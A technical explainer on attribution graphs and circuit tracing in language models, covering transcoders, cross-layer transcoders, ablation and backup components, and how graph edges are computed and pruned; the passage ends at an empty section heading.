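# Attribution graphs and circuit tracing in language models, and how ablation separates core from redundant nodes

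## What an attribution graph claims and what ablation can test

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps inside a language model that lead to one predicted word on one prompt. Its nodes are pieces of the input, internal units active on that prompt, and candidate outputs. Each edge has a number for how much one node contributes to another. Building these graphs and reading mechanisms from them is called circuit tracing. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by their internal parts. The field's main experimental check is ablation, in which a researcher overwrites the value of some part with an uninformative one, runs the model again and measures the change.

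Ablating a node with large edge weights in the attribution graph may barely change the model's answer, either because another part of the model compensates for its loss or because the node only repeats information that a neighbouring node already carries. Investigators therefore have to find out which nodes the answer depends on.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. To produce each one, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the difference between two logits because it determines the odds between two answers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on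 unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, a gap that corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

The residual stream runs from the input to the logits and holds a vector at each token position. Each vector starts as the sum of a code for the token and a code for its position. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. If the stream holds x and the layer produces y, the next layer reads x + y. This addition makes it possible to split a result into contributions.

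Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several heads, and each head has an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much it draws from each earlier position. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each. MLP layers use neurons to process each position separately.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor nodes for a graph. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property shared by all three and found none. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The usual explanation for this mixing is superposition, in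 which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

Olah and colleagues proposed a different unit, the feature, which they defined as a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. Both terms have since changed meaning. In an attribution graph, a feature is a unit learned by a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each feature is inactive at most positions and can usually be read as one concept, such as "Texas". "Circuit" now refers to almost any subgraph responsible for a behaviour, and Wang and colleagues use whole attention heads as its nodes.

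### What the graph claims

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines the edge from a source feature to a target as the source's activation multiplied by the weight of the linear path between them. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so its edge is worth 2. If the other incoming edges are worth 1.5 and −0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 3, and "Texas" supplies 2 of it.

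The sum is exact because the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values on that prompt, so the remaining connections between features are linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on the same freezing for models that take images as well as text.

An edge therefore gives the amount of the target's input that came from the source, with everything else as it was. Each graph covers only one prompt, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. For example, a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The graph also describes a substitute model, in which transcoder features replace the MLP layers. With error terms added,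 the substitute reproduces the original's outputs on the prompt, but it may compute them differently.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also leaves out how words affect where the attention heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it correctly completed with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, but they suspect that it matters by affecting where the heads attend.

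For these reasons the researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

### Why attribution and ablation can disagree

Attribution divides the credit for an outcome among the nodes, while ablation measures what happens when a node is removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example from the study of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at the same bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and smashes it, so she gets all the credit. But without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so judged by removal, her throw made no difference. Neither did Billy's, since Suzy's rock breaks the bottle without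 his. The bottle survives only if both throws are removed, or if Suzy's is removed and someone catches Billy's rock.

GPT-2 small behaves much this way on the sentences about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues found three heads in the late layers that attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, and named them name movers. When they knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads that do not normally move the name to the output took over. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, also found that the same removal reduced the margin only slightly, by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%.

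Testing components one at a time can even reverse their ranking. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the two groups of heads by removal, the backups scored 0.74 and the original name movers 0.14. They then held selected later components at their ordinary values during the test, so that those components could not compensate for the removal. The name movers then scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

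Removing a node tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. The reverse experiment tests whether the node is sufficient. It starts from a run on a different prompt, where the behaviour is absent, inserts the node's value from the original run, and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Suzy's and Billy's throws would both pass this second test, because either rock alone would break the bottle. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider strict necessity too narrow a standard for graphs in which several mechanisms work in parallel.

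Features can also have small numbers in the graph but a large effect when removed. "National" may be such a case, but the ablations in *Circuit Tracing* cannot show whether it is, because they, like the graph, keep the attention patterns fixed. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the word's features and let the model recompute attention.

The two measures generally agree. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. Part of that agreement comes from the set-up because, as they acknowledge, the direct effects are almost certain to match when attention is frozen.

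Ablation could not replace the graph. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that a complete causal account of n components requires an intervention on every subset of them, which takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. For one of the pruned graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, which has 55 nodes, that would be about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ runs.

### Three structures behind similar graphs

A hypothetical graph has an early feature A, a later feature B, an edge from A to B, and edges from both to the answer. A may supply a fact from which B derives a new one, B may get enough input from elsewhere to support the answer without A, or B may just repeat A. The graph can look the same in all three cases, with similar edge weights.

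The best-known chain of distinct steps comes from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Haiku, with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to "say Austin". Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and had little effect on "say a capital", as expected from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence, because the answer is hard to explain unless the state was a real intermediate step. However, the graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "Austin", and the joint review describes the same mixture of intermediate steps and shortcuts in Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B.

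Parallel paths are harder to judge because an attribution graph can give them the same numbers whether the model needs both paths or only one. Suppose a graph shows two paths each adding 3 to the logit of the correct answer, which would otherwise be 0. If the highest competing logit is 5, the model needs both paths to choose the correct answer, but if it is 2, either path is enough.

Published cases include both cooperation and redundancy. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues traced one path from the words about sport and another from the name. Suppressing either path had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller effect on the other path, so the two paths cooperate. The name movers and their backups are closer to a toy example from Wang and colleagues, in which two complete circuits are joined by an OR. Finding one of these circuits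 explains the behaviour but misses half of the mechanism.

In the remaining structure, one feature has the effect, and the others accompany it, copy it or follow from it. Ameisen and colleagues give a likely example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. With cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, the whole path collapses into features in layer 1. A reader of the first graph could easily mistake one repeated concept for a seven-step computation.

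The repeated copies may still have a function, though. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so a signal may need amplifying to stay detectable. The Copenhagen features in the first graph also excite a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The collapsed graph doesn't show this interaction, so if the original model works this way too, the collapsed graph is simpler but less accurate.

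### Core, redundant and halo nodes

A core node is one whose removal damages the behaviour even when the rest of the model's activations can change in response. A redundant node can produce the behaviour, but removing it alone has little effect because another node does the same thing. A halo node has a high attribution score because it accompanies, copies or is driven by one effective feature, but it adds no separate step to the computation. "Attribution halo" is a descriptive label with no standard definition in the literature. Ameisen and colleagues discuss related phenomena as amplification and as "similar features", which they group by hand into supernodes.

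Merging can hide the difference between these roles. Three features in the acronym graph respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three feed the same later nodes. One may produce the whole effect on those nodes while the other two are only active alongside it, or each may contribute part of the effect. Ameisen and colleagues lean towards the second reading of such groups in general, regarding individual features as partial contributors to a mechanism.

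A node can help produce the behaviour in the intact model and still be redundant, because "core" and "redundant" describe only what the behaviour depends on. The name movers, for example, write "Mary" to the output in the intact model but are redundant by the definition above. The label can also change with the number of nodes ablated together, because removing the name movers along with their backups does much more damage than the individual effects would suggest. The labels also depend on the prompts, the measure of behaviour and the value that replaces the ablated one.

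A redundant node may be missing from the graph. Attribution graphs normally show only features that are active on the prompt, but a backup can stay inactive until an ablation triggers self-repair, in which later components compensate within the same run. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be identical to an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. The two differ only once the primary component is removed, so even a careful reading of the original graph would not reveal such a backup.

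### How the method developed

Olah and colleagues read their first circuits directly from the weights of an image classifier. Wang and colleagues applied the idea to a language model, working backwards from the logits by hand to assemble a circuit of 26 attention heads. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a procedure that tests the parts of a model one after another. Each test requires a run of the model, so others turned to attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate many effects at once. These estimates take little compute but, according to *Matryoshka attribution*, can be unreliable. The searches produced a set of heads and layers, and researchers still had to work out what each one did.

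Graphs made of readable features followed in 2024, when Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues used transcoders to trace single prompts. Anthropic's two papers of 27 March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* and its companion on Haiku, added cross-layer transcoders, error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct, and a more global way of pruning. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for open-weight models, with an interface on the website Neuronpedia. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint review. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds its graphs with the same library and limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential features. Research on backups has developed separately. Both Gong and colleagues and Vaidyanathan and colleagues experimented on attention heads, so their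 results don't show how often transcoder features back each other up.

### The order of work

The investigator first chooses the units, because a concept for which the transcoder has no feature can enter the graph only as unexplained error. The investigator then computes the graph for a prompt and prunes it until a person can read it. Labels and groupings should be fixed before any ablation; Lindsey and colleagues followed this rule so that the results could not influence the grouping. The investigator then ablates nodes and edges, first singly and then jointly, and in at least some runs leaves the rest of the model free to respond. Only then can the investigator judge which nodes are core, which are redundant and which belong to a halo, and whether the graph contains a circuit of several features at all.

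## Replacing the model's layers with readable features

An attribution graph can show only the kinds of unit that its builder chose in advance. These can be the model's own neurons, the features of a sparse autoencoder, or the features of a transcoder, which may write to one layer or to many. The choice determines whether the edges between units have exact values and how much of the computation is left as unexplained error.

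### Describing a state or a computation

A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that takes a vector from inside the model, translates it into a few active features and rebuilds the same vector from them. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, define it by two equations:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df

The vector from the model is x, and f is the list of feature activations. The encoder matrix E and the offsets b determine how strongly each feature responds to x, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the activations. The second term keeps most features inactive. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse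 reconstruction.

A transcoder uses the same equations as an autoencoder but has a different training target. It takes the vector x that enters an MLP layer and learns to approximate y, the vector that the layer produces from x. It therefore describes a step of the model's computation, whereas an autoencoder describes what the model represents at one point.

When autoencoders supply the features before and after an MLP layer, an edge between two of those features has no fixed strength. The earlier feature can affect the later one through a very large number of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to its total input, so the strength of the connection depends on everything else in the prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt may show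 that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether Polish surnames always do.

Between two transcoder features the connection is much simpler. The earlier feature adds its decoder vector d to the residual stream, scaled by its activation z. The later feature's encoder vector e measures how much of the stream points in its own direction. If both features are at the same token position, the direct contribution of one to the other is

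z × (d · e)

Only z depends on the prompt. The dot product d · e is the weight of the path between the two features, a constant determined by the trained transcoders. For example, if d = (1, 0.5) and e = (0.4, 0.2), the weight is 0.5. If the features are at different positions, an attention head has to carry the vector between them, and the contribution also depends on the head's attention weight and on a fixed matrix that the head applies.

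The constant part is the same for every prompt, so researchers can use it to work out what a feature does without any example text. Dunefsky and colleagues took one early feature of GPT-2 small and computed how strongly the code of each token in the vocabulary would activate it. The highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish surnames.

A transcoder also contains a nonlinear function, but Ge and colleagues explain that it does less harm than the one in the MLP layer because it acts on sparse, readable features. The function therefore sits inside a node of the graph, and the edges between nodes stay linear. Longer paths are not linear, because weakening an early feature may push a middle one to zero, after which weakening the early feature further has no effect through the middle one.

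These simple edges don't seem to make features much less readable. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from the same layer of the language model Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 autoencoder features appeared to respond to a single token regardless of context. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as autoencoders with the same number of active features. The comparison may favour transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for both kinds of network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) counts such tuning as a confound.

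### Letting one feature write to many layers

To avoid near-duplicates like the chain of Copenhagen features, Ameisen and colleagues designed the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a single feature can supply many layers. At each token position, it computes

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, Eₖ is that layer's encoder matrix and aₖ is the list of its feature activations. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The decoder matrix Dⱼₖ converts the activations of layer j's features into a contribution to layer k's MLP output. The sum of these contributions over layers 1 to k is ŷₖ, the reconstruction of the true output yₖ. Each feature reads from one layer but has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so it can add different directions at layers 5 and 9.

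Training minimises the sum of two terms:

reconstruction loss = Σₖ ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖²

sparsity penalty = λ Σₖ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₖᵢ‖ · aₖᵢ)

The first adds up the squared errors of all layers. In the second, aₖᵢ is the activation of feature i in layer k, and ‖dₖᵢ‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors concatenated into one. Without this length, the network could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors in proportion. Because tanh rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly. If the expression in the brackets grows from 1 to 3, tanh grows only from 0.76 to 0.995, whereas the autoencoder's penalty would triple. The researchers choose c, which sets how soon the curve levels off, and λ, which sets how heavily sparsity is weighted relative to accuracy.

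Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. The largest for Haiku, the more capable model, had nearly twice the error (21.7%) despite having three times as many features, with an average of 235 active per token.

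### From full replacement to exact agreement

The hardest test of a CLT is to replace all the MLP outputs with its reconstructions and run the resulting replacement model. Attention works as usual, but every layer now receives a slightly wrong residual stream, from which the CLT computes its next reconstruction, so errors can compound. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts.

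*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives this figure as about half of prompts from the Pile, a public text collection. But Ameisen and colleagues excluded trivial cases by keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The match would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

A 50% match is too low to explain individual answers, so researchers build a second, local replacement model for each prompt. They first run the original model and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the divisors that rescale the residual stream before each layer. They then replace the MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions and add the error term yₖ − ŷₖ at every layer and token position to restore the MLP's true output. They also hold the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values. *Latent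 Planning Emerges with Scale* explains that the attention heads still carry information between positions, but with constant weights. The only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' thresholds.

For example, if an MLP layer outputs (3, 1) and the transcoder reconstructs this as (2.6, 1.3), the error term is (0.4, −0.3). Adding the error term to the reconstruction gives the layer's true output.

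On that prompt, all activations and logits of the local replacement model equal those of the original. This agreement guarantees that each feature's incoming edges add up to its true total input. It doesn't show that the transcoder is good, because even a transcoder that returned zero everywhere would produce the same agreement, with the error terms containing the whole of every MLP output.

Adding the error term does not guarantee that the local model and the original model respond the same way to a change. Suppose that ablating an early feature changes the MLP output in the example to (2, 1) and the reconstruction to (2.2, 1.2). The correct error term would now be (−0.2, −0.2), but the local model still adds (0.4, −0.3) and outputs (2.6, 0.9). Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther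 from it.

They measured the drift by applying the same disturbance to both models with attention frozen. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded over the following layers, more in the size of the changes than in their direction. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLP outputs better but did slightly worse in this test, so a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the two models respond alike to a disturbance.

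A graph can also be useless even when the replacement model's output exactly matches the original's. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware with scrambled letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Frozen attention caused a different failure. Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but does not show why the model attended to that word.

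### Cost, graph size and risk

The main extra cost of a CLT comes from its decoders. A feature needs a decoder vector for its own layer and for each later one, so a CLT has roughly half as many decoder parameters per feature as the model has layers, measured in units of a per-layer transcoder's single vector. For Google's Gemma 2 models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate the following training costs, assuming that the processors run at half their theoretical speed:

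| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | Hours on one H100 processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 |

In experiments with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) performed as well as per-layer transcoders on some measures and better on others, because a CLT needs fewer features in total. But sharing features across layers does not always save computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the acausal crosscoder, a related design, needed about twice the computation of per-layer autoencoders to reach the same loss when the compute budget was large.

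In return, a CLT produces shorter graphs. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from input to output has a length of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Less of the computation also starts in error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

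| Unit | Cost | Effect on the graph | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Little or no training | Many nodes, often with mixed meanings | A label fits only a neuron's strongest activations |
| Autoencoder features | One dictionary per location | Readable nodes, but edges through MLP layers vary with the prompt | An edge holds only for small changes around one prompt |
| Per-layer transcoder features | One decoder vector per feature | Exact edges, near-duplicate nodes in successive layers | One missing feature can break a long chain |
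| Cross-layer transcoder features | Several decoder vectors per feature | Exact edges, shorter paths | The graph may skip steps that the model takes |

The two transcoder designs matched the original model's response to disturbances about equally well. Per-layer transcoders matched the size of the changes better one layer after the disturbance, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster. An investigator who cares about the order of the steps could therefore start with per-layer transcoders and accept the longer graph.

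### How many transcoder features are neurons

Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons with weak activations set to zero. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that a small correction to the neurons' output changes this result. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically about 50, and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two units. This version also performed poorly on Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, until they trained a linear map to adjust the remaining neurons' output. With the map, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the neurons still reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

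They also found that many transcoder features closely match individual neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Across 13 openly released transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features make up around half of the active features in late layers. In the Gemma 3 family, this share rises from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. Neuron features are much rarer in early layers.

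Neuron features are also more likely to reappear when someone retrains the transcoder from a different random start. In a dictionary of 32,000 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. In a dictionary of a million features, about 98% had no close match in the second run, and fewer than half of the roughly 22,000 that did were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who report these counts, argue that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP layer, but the million-feature counts make this look too strong for wide dictionaries. Because so many features lack a match, a node in a graph may depend on the random start of the transcoder's training. An investigator can check an important node by looking for its counterpart in a second dictionary or among the neurons.

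Transcoders remain better than neurons at isolating narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons also become harder to interpret when their weaker activations are included. Researchers have still built useful circuits from neurons, which also provide a way to check a graph made with transcoders with little extra work.

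### Open dictionaries and cheaper training

Researchers working on Gemma, Qwen or Llama models can start from one of the released dictionaries instead of training their own. Those who want a CLT for another model can now train one with the open library presented in *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which also describes the CLT's features automatically and draws attribution graphs.

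The library's main challenge is the size of the decoders. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. At a vector width of 2,048, its decoders contain about 18 billion numbers, compared with about 1 billion parameters in the language model itself. The library splits the features across processors and adds up the partial reconstructions. Once few enough features are active for it to save time, the library looks up only the decoder vectors of those features. It also compresses the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

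Training on 300 million tokens of text took 17 hours on eight H100 processors, or 136 processor-hours. That is almost two thirds of Anthropic's estimate for Gemma 2 2B, even though the model was smaller, the CLT had about half as many features and training used less than a third of the tokens. Training a CLT may therefore take considerably more compute than Anthropic's estimates suggest.

Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with a replacement score of about 0.8. The unexplained share is similar to or somewhat larger than the error Ameisen and colleagues found for Haiku. The replacement score is higher than the 0.61 above, but it comes from different models and prompts. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable, so they still minimise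 reconstruction error as a proxy.

An investigator who wants to know only what fine-tuning changed can use a much smaller dictionary. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) kept a base model's MLP layers and trained transcoders to supply the difference between those layers and a fine-tuned model's. They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and a version of it that writes out long chains of reasoning. On average, between 0.1 and 10 features per layer were active on a token, compared with 20 to 200 in typical transcoders that replace a whole layer. With 10 active features, the adapted model's top prediction differed from the fine-tuned model's on 9.2% of tokens, compared with 28.5% when the researchers used the base model's MLP layers without adapters. This method does not explain the base model's own MLP computations.

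During training, Hu and colleagues also penalised errors that appear when adapted and original layers are combined in one model. Without this penalty, the reconstruction error stayed low, but mixing the two kinds of layer distorted the predictions much more. Like the disturbance tests on CLTs, this result suggests that a dictionary's reconstruction error is a poor guide to how well its layers work with the rest of the model.

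### Explaining or replacing attention

Transcoders replace only MLP layers, so on prompts like the one about Aunt Sally they leave the decisive step unexplained. One remedy is to keep the original attention heads and explain their patterns. A head's attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the attending position and one from the attended position. Ge and colleagues split each vector into features, which turns the score into a sum over pairs of features. They studied how GPT-2 small completes the second "WebM" in the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." One head attends from the second "Web" to the first "M", so it can copy the "M". The largest contributions to its score come from pairs that combine a "Web" feature at the attending position with a feature at the attended position that marks a token as following "Web".

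*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added explanations of this kind to attribution graphs. The main difficulty is the number of feature pairs. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head at those positions alone.

Other researchers replace the attention heads, because one head may perform several functions and several heads may share a function. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, describes a multitoken transcoder in which each feature has its own attention pattern, a mix of the original heads' patterns. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a layer called Lorsa to imitate an attention layer. They describe Lorsa as having far more heads than the original, but with only a few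 active on each token and each writing in a single direction. A Lorsa head can therefore serve as a node in a graph, like a transcoder feature.

In February 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders and called the result a complete replacement model, according to *Llamascopium*, the page for the team's software package. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers attribution graphs based on this kind of model for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention node, the interface lists the features and pairs of features that contribute most to where the node attends.

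Replacing attention adds another approximation, with its own errors. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) notes that a substantial fraction of Lorsa's parameters are dead, meaning they contribute nothing. The paper traces part of the problem to random starting values, because attention outputs occupy only a small part of the available space. When each group of Lorsa heads instead started inside the part used by the corresponding original head, the number of dead parameters fell sharply and the reconstruction improved.

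## Computing the edges and pruning the graph

After choosing a transcoder and building the local replacement model for a prompt, an investigator can calculate the exact weight of every edge in the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues found about a hundred active features per token, which can produce millions of edges even on a short prompt, far too many to read. The investigator therefore has to rank the nodes and discard most of them, and the ranking method affects which nodes look important.

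### The weight of an edge

A feature's pre-activation is its total input before its threshold applies. It equals the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream at its layer and position, plus a constant bias. With the attention patterns and rescaling divisors frozen, each earlier token, feature or error term contributes separately to this total.

For a source feature s and a target t, that contribution is

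edge(s → t) = aₛ × Σₗ (dₛₗ · Jₗeₜ)

The source has activation aₛ and writes the decoder vector dₛₗ to layer l. The target's encoder vector is eₜ. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target. Jₗ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that links the residual stream where the source writes to the stream where the target reads. Multiplying eₜ by Jₗ gives the direction in which the source has to write to excite the target.

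Ameisen and colleagues also hold the MLP outputs constant when they compute the Jacobian, so an edge measures only the direct effect. If "Dallas" excites "Texas" and "Texas" excites "say Austin", that route appears as two edges and adds nothing to the edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin". The Jacobian is then a sum over routes through the attention layers. At each layer, a vector either stays in the residual stream unchanged or passes through a head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and by the head's fixed matrix.

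In an invented example, a "Digital" feature has activation 2 and writes (1, 0) to layer 5 and (0.5, 1) to layer 6. One head in layer 7 attends from the target's position to the word "Digital" with weight 0.6 and otherwise leaves vectors unchanged. The target, in layer 8, has the encoder vector (0.5, 0.25). These decoder vectors add up to (1.5, 1), whose dot product with the encoder vector is 1. Multiplying by the attention weight and the activation gives an edge of 1 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the head attended with weight 0.3 on another prompt, the same activation would give an edge of 0.6.

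Edges from token and error nodes follow the same formula, with the node's own vector in place of the activation and decoder vectors. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the transcoder doesn't show where the errors come from. A target's incoming edges sum to its pre-activation, excluding the bias. If the target is active, its threshold passes the pre-activation on unchanged, so the edges also account for its activation.

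### One backward pass per target

Running a backward pass from each target is much faster than following every source forward to every target. A backward pass is the procedure that computes gradients when a network is trained. With the nonlinear parts frozen, one pass from the target's encoder vector yields Jₗeₜ for every layer and position. The dot products with the decoder vectors then give all the target's incoming edges. A prompt with 1,000 active features needs about 1,000 backward passes, although those features have close to half a million possible edges between them.

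This still takes a lot of computation for long prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph adaptively, starting from the logits and repeatedly computing the incoming edges of the features that seem most influential so far. The public library *circuit-tracer*, announced by Anthropic in 2025 and described by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), also allows a limit on the number of nodes. The default is 7,500 features, according to a fork's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The library can handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. Because transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, the library keeps their decoders on disk until it needs them.

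The user also has to decide what the graph should explain. By default, the library starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer account for 95% of the probability. It can also start from the difference between two logits, which is often better for explaining why a model preferred one answer to another. For example, a feature that raises "Austin" and "Houston" equally has a large edge to the "Austin" logit but no edge to the difference between the two logits.

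### Edges estimated from gradients

Marks and colleagues had already built graphs of autoencoder features, which they called sparse feature circuits, to study subject–verb agreement and gender bias. According to Hanna and colleagues, a node's weight in these circuits is how much the model's performance would change if the feature were set to zero, and an edge's weight is the direct effect of one feature on another. Marks and colleagues estimated both weights from gradients, using an extension of attribution patching. Hanna and colleagues describe this method as faster than ablating each feature but lower in quality.

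Simple gradient estimates can be inaccurate because of the neurons between two autoencoder features. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from the source feature and −2 from everything else, and outputs its total input of 1. At that point its output rises by one unit for each unit of input, so the gradient estimate of the source's effect is 3. Removing the source would lower the neuron's input to −2 and its output to zero, a change of only 1.

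No neurons lie between two transcoder features, so an edge of 3 means that the source contributes exactly 3 to the target's pre-activation. Ablating the source can still lower the target's activation by less than 3, because the target has its own threshold. For example, if the target's pre-activation of 1 is the sum of 3 from one source and −2 from the rest, removing that source lowers the pre-activation to −2 but the activation only from 1 to 0.

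The two kinds of graph also differ in scope. Earlier tools required a dataset of prompts and a measure of performance, whereas Hanna and colleagues' library needs only one prompt, so its graphs are easier to make but each describes less.

### Influence through all paths

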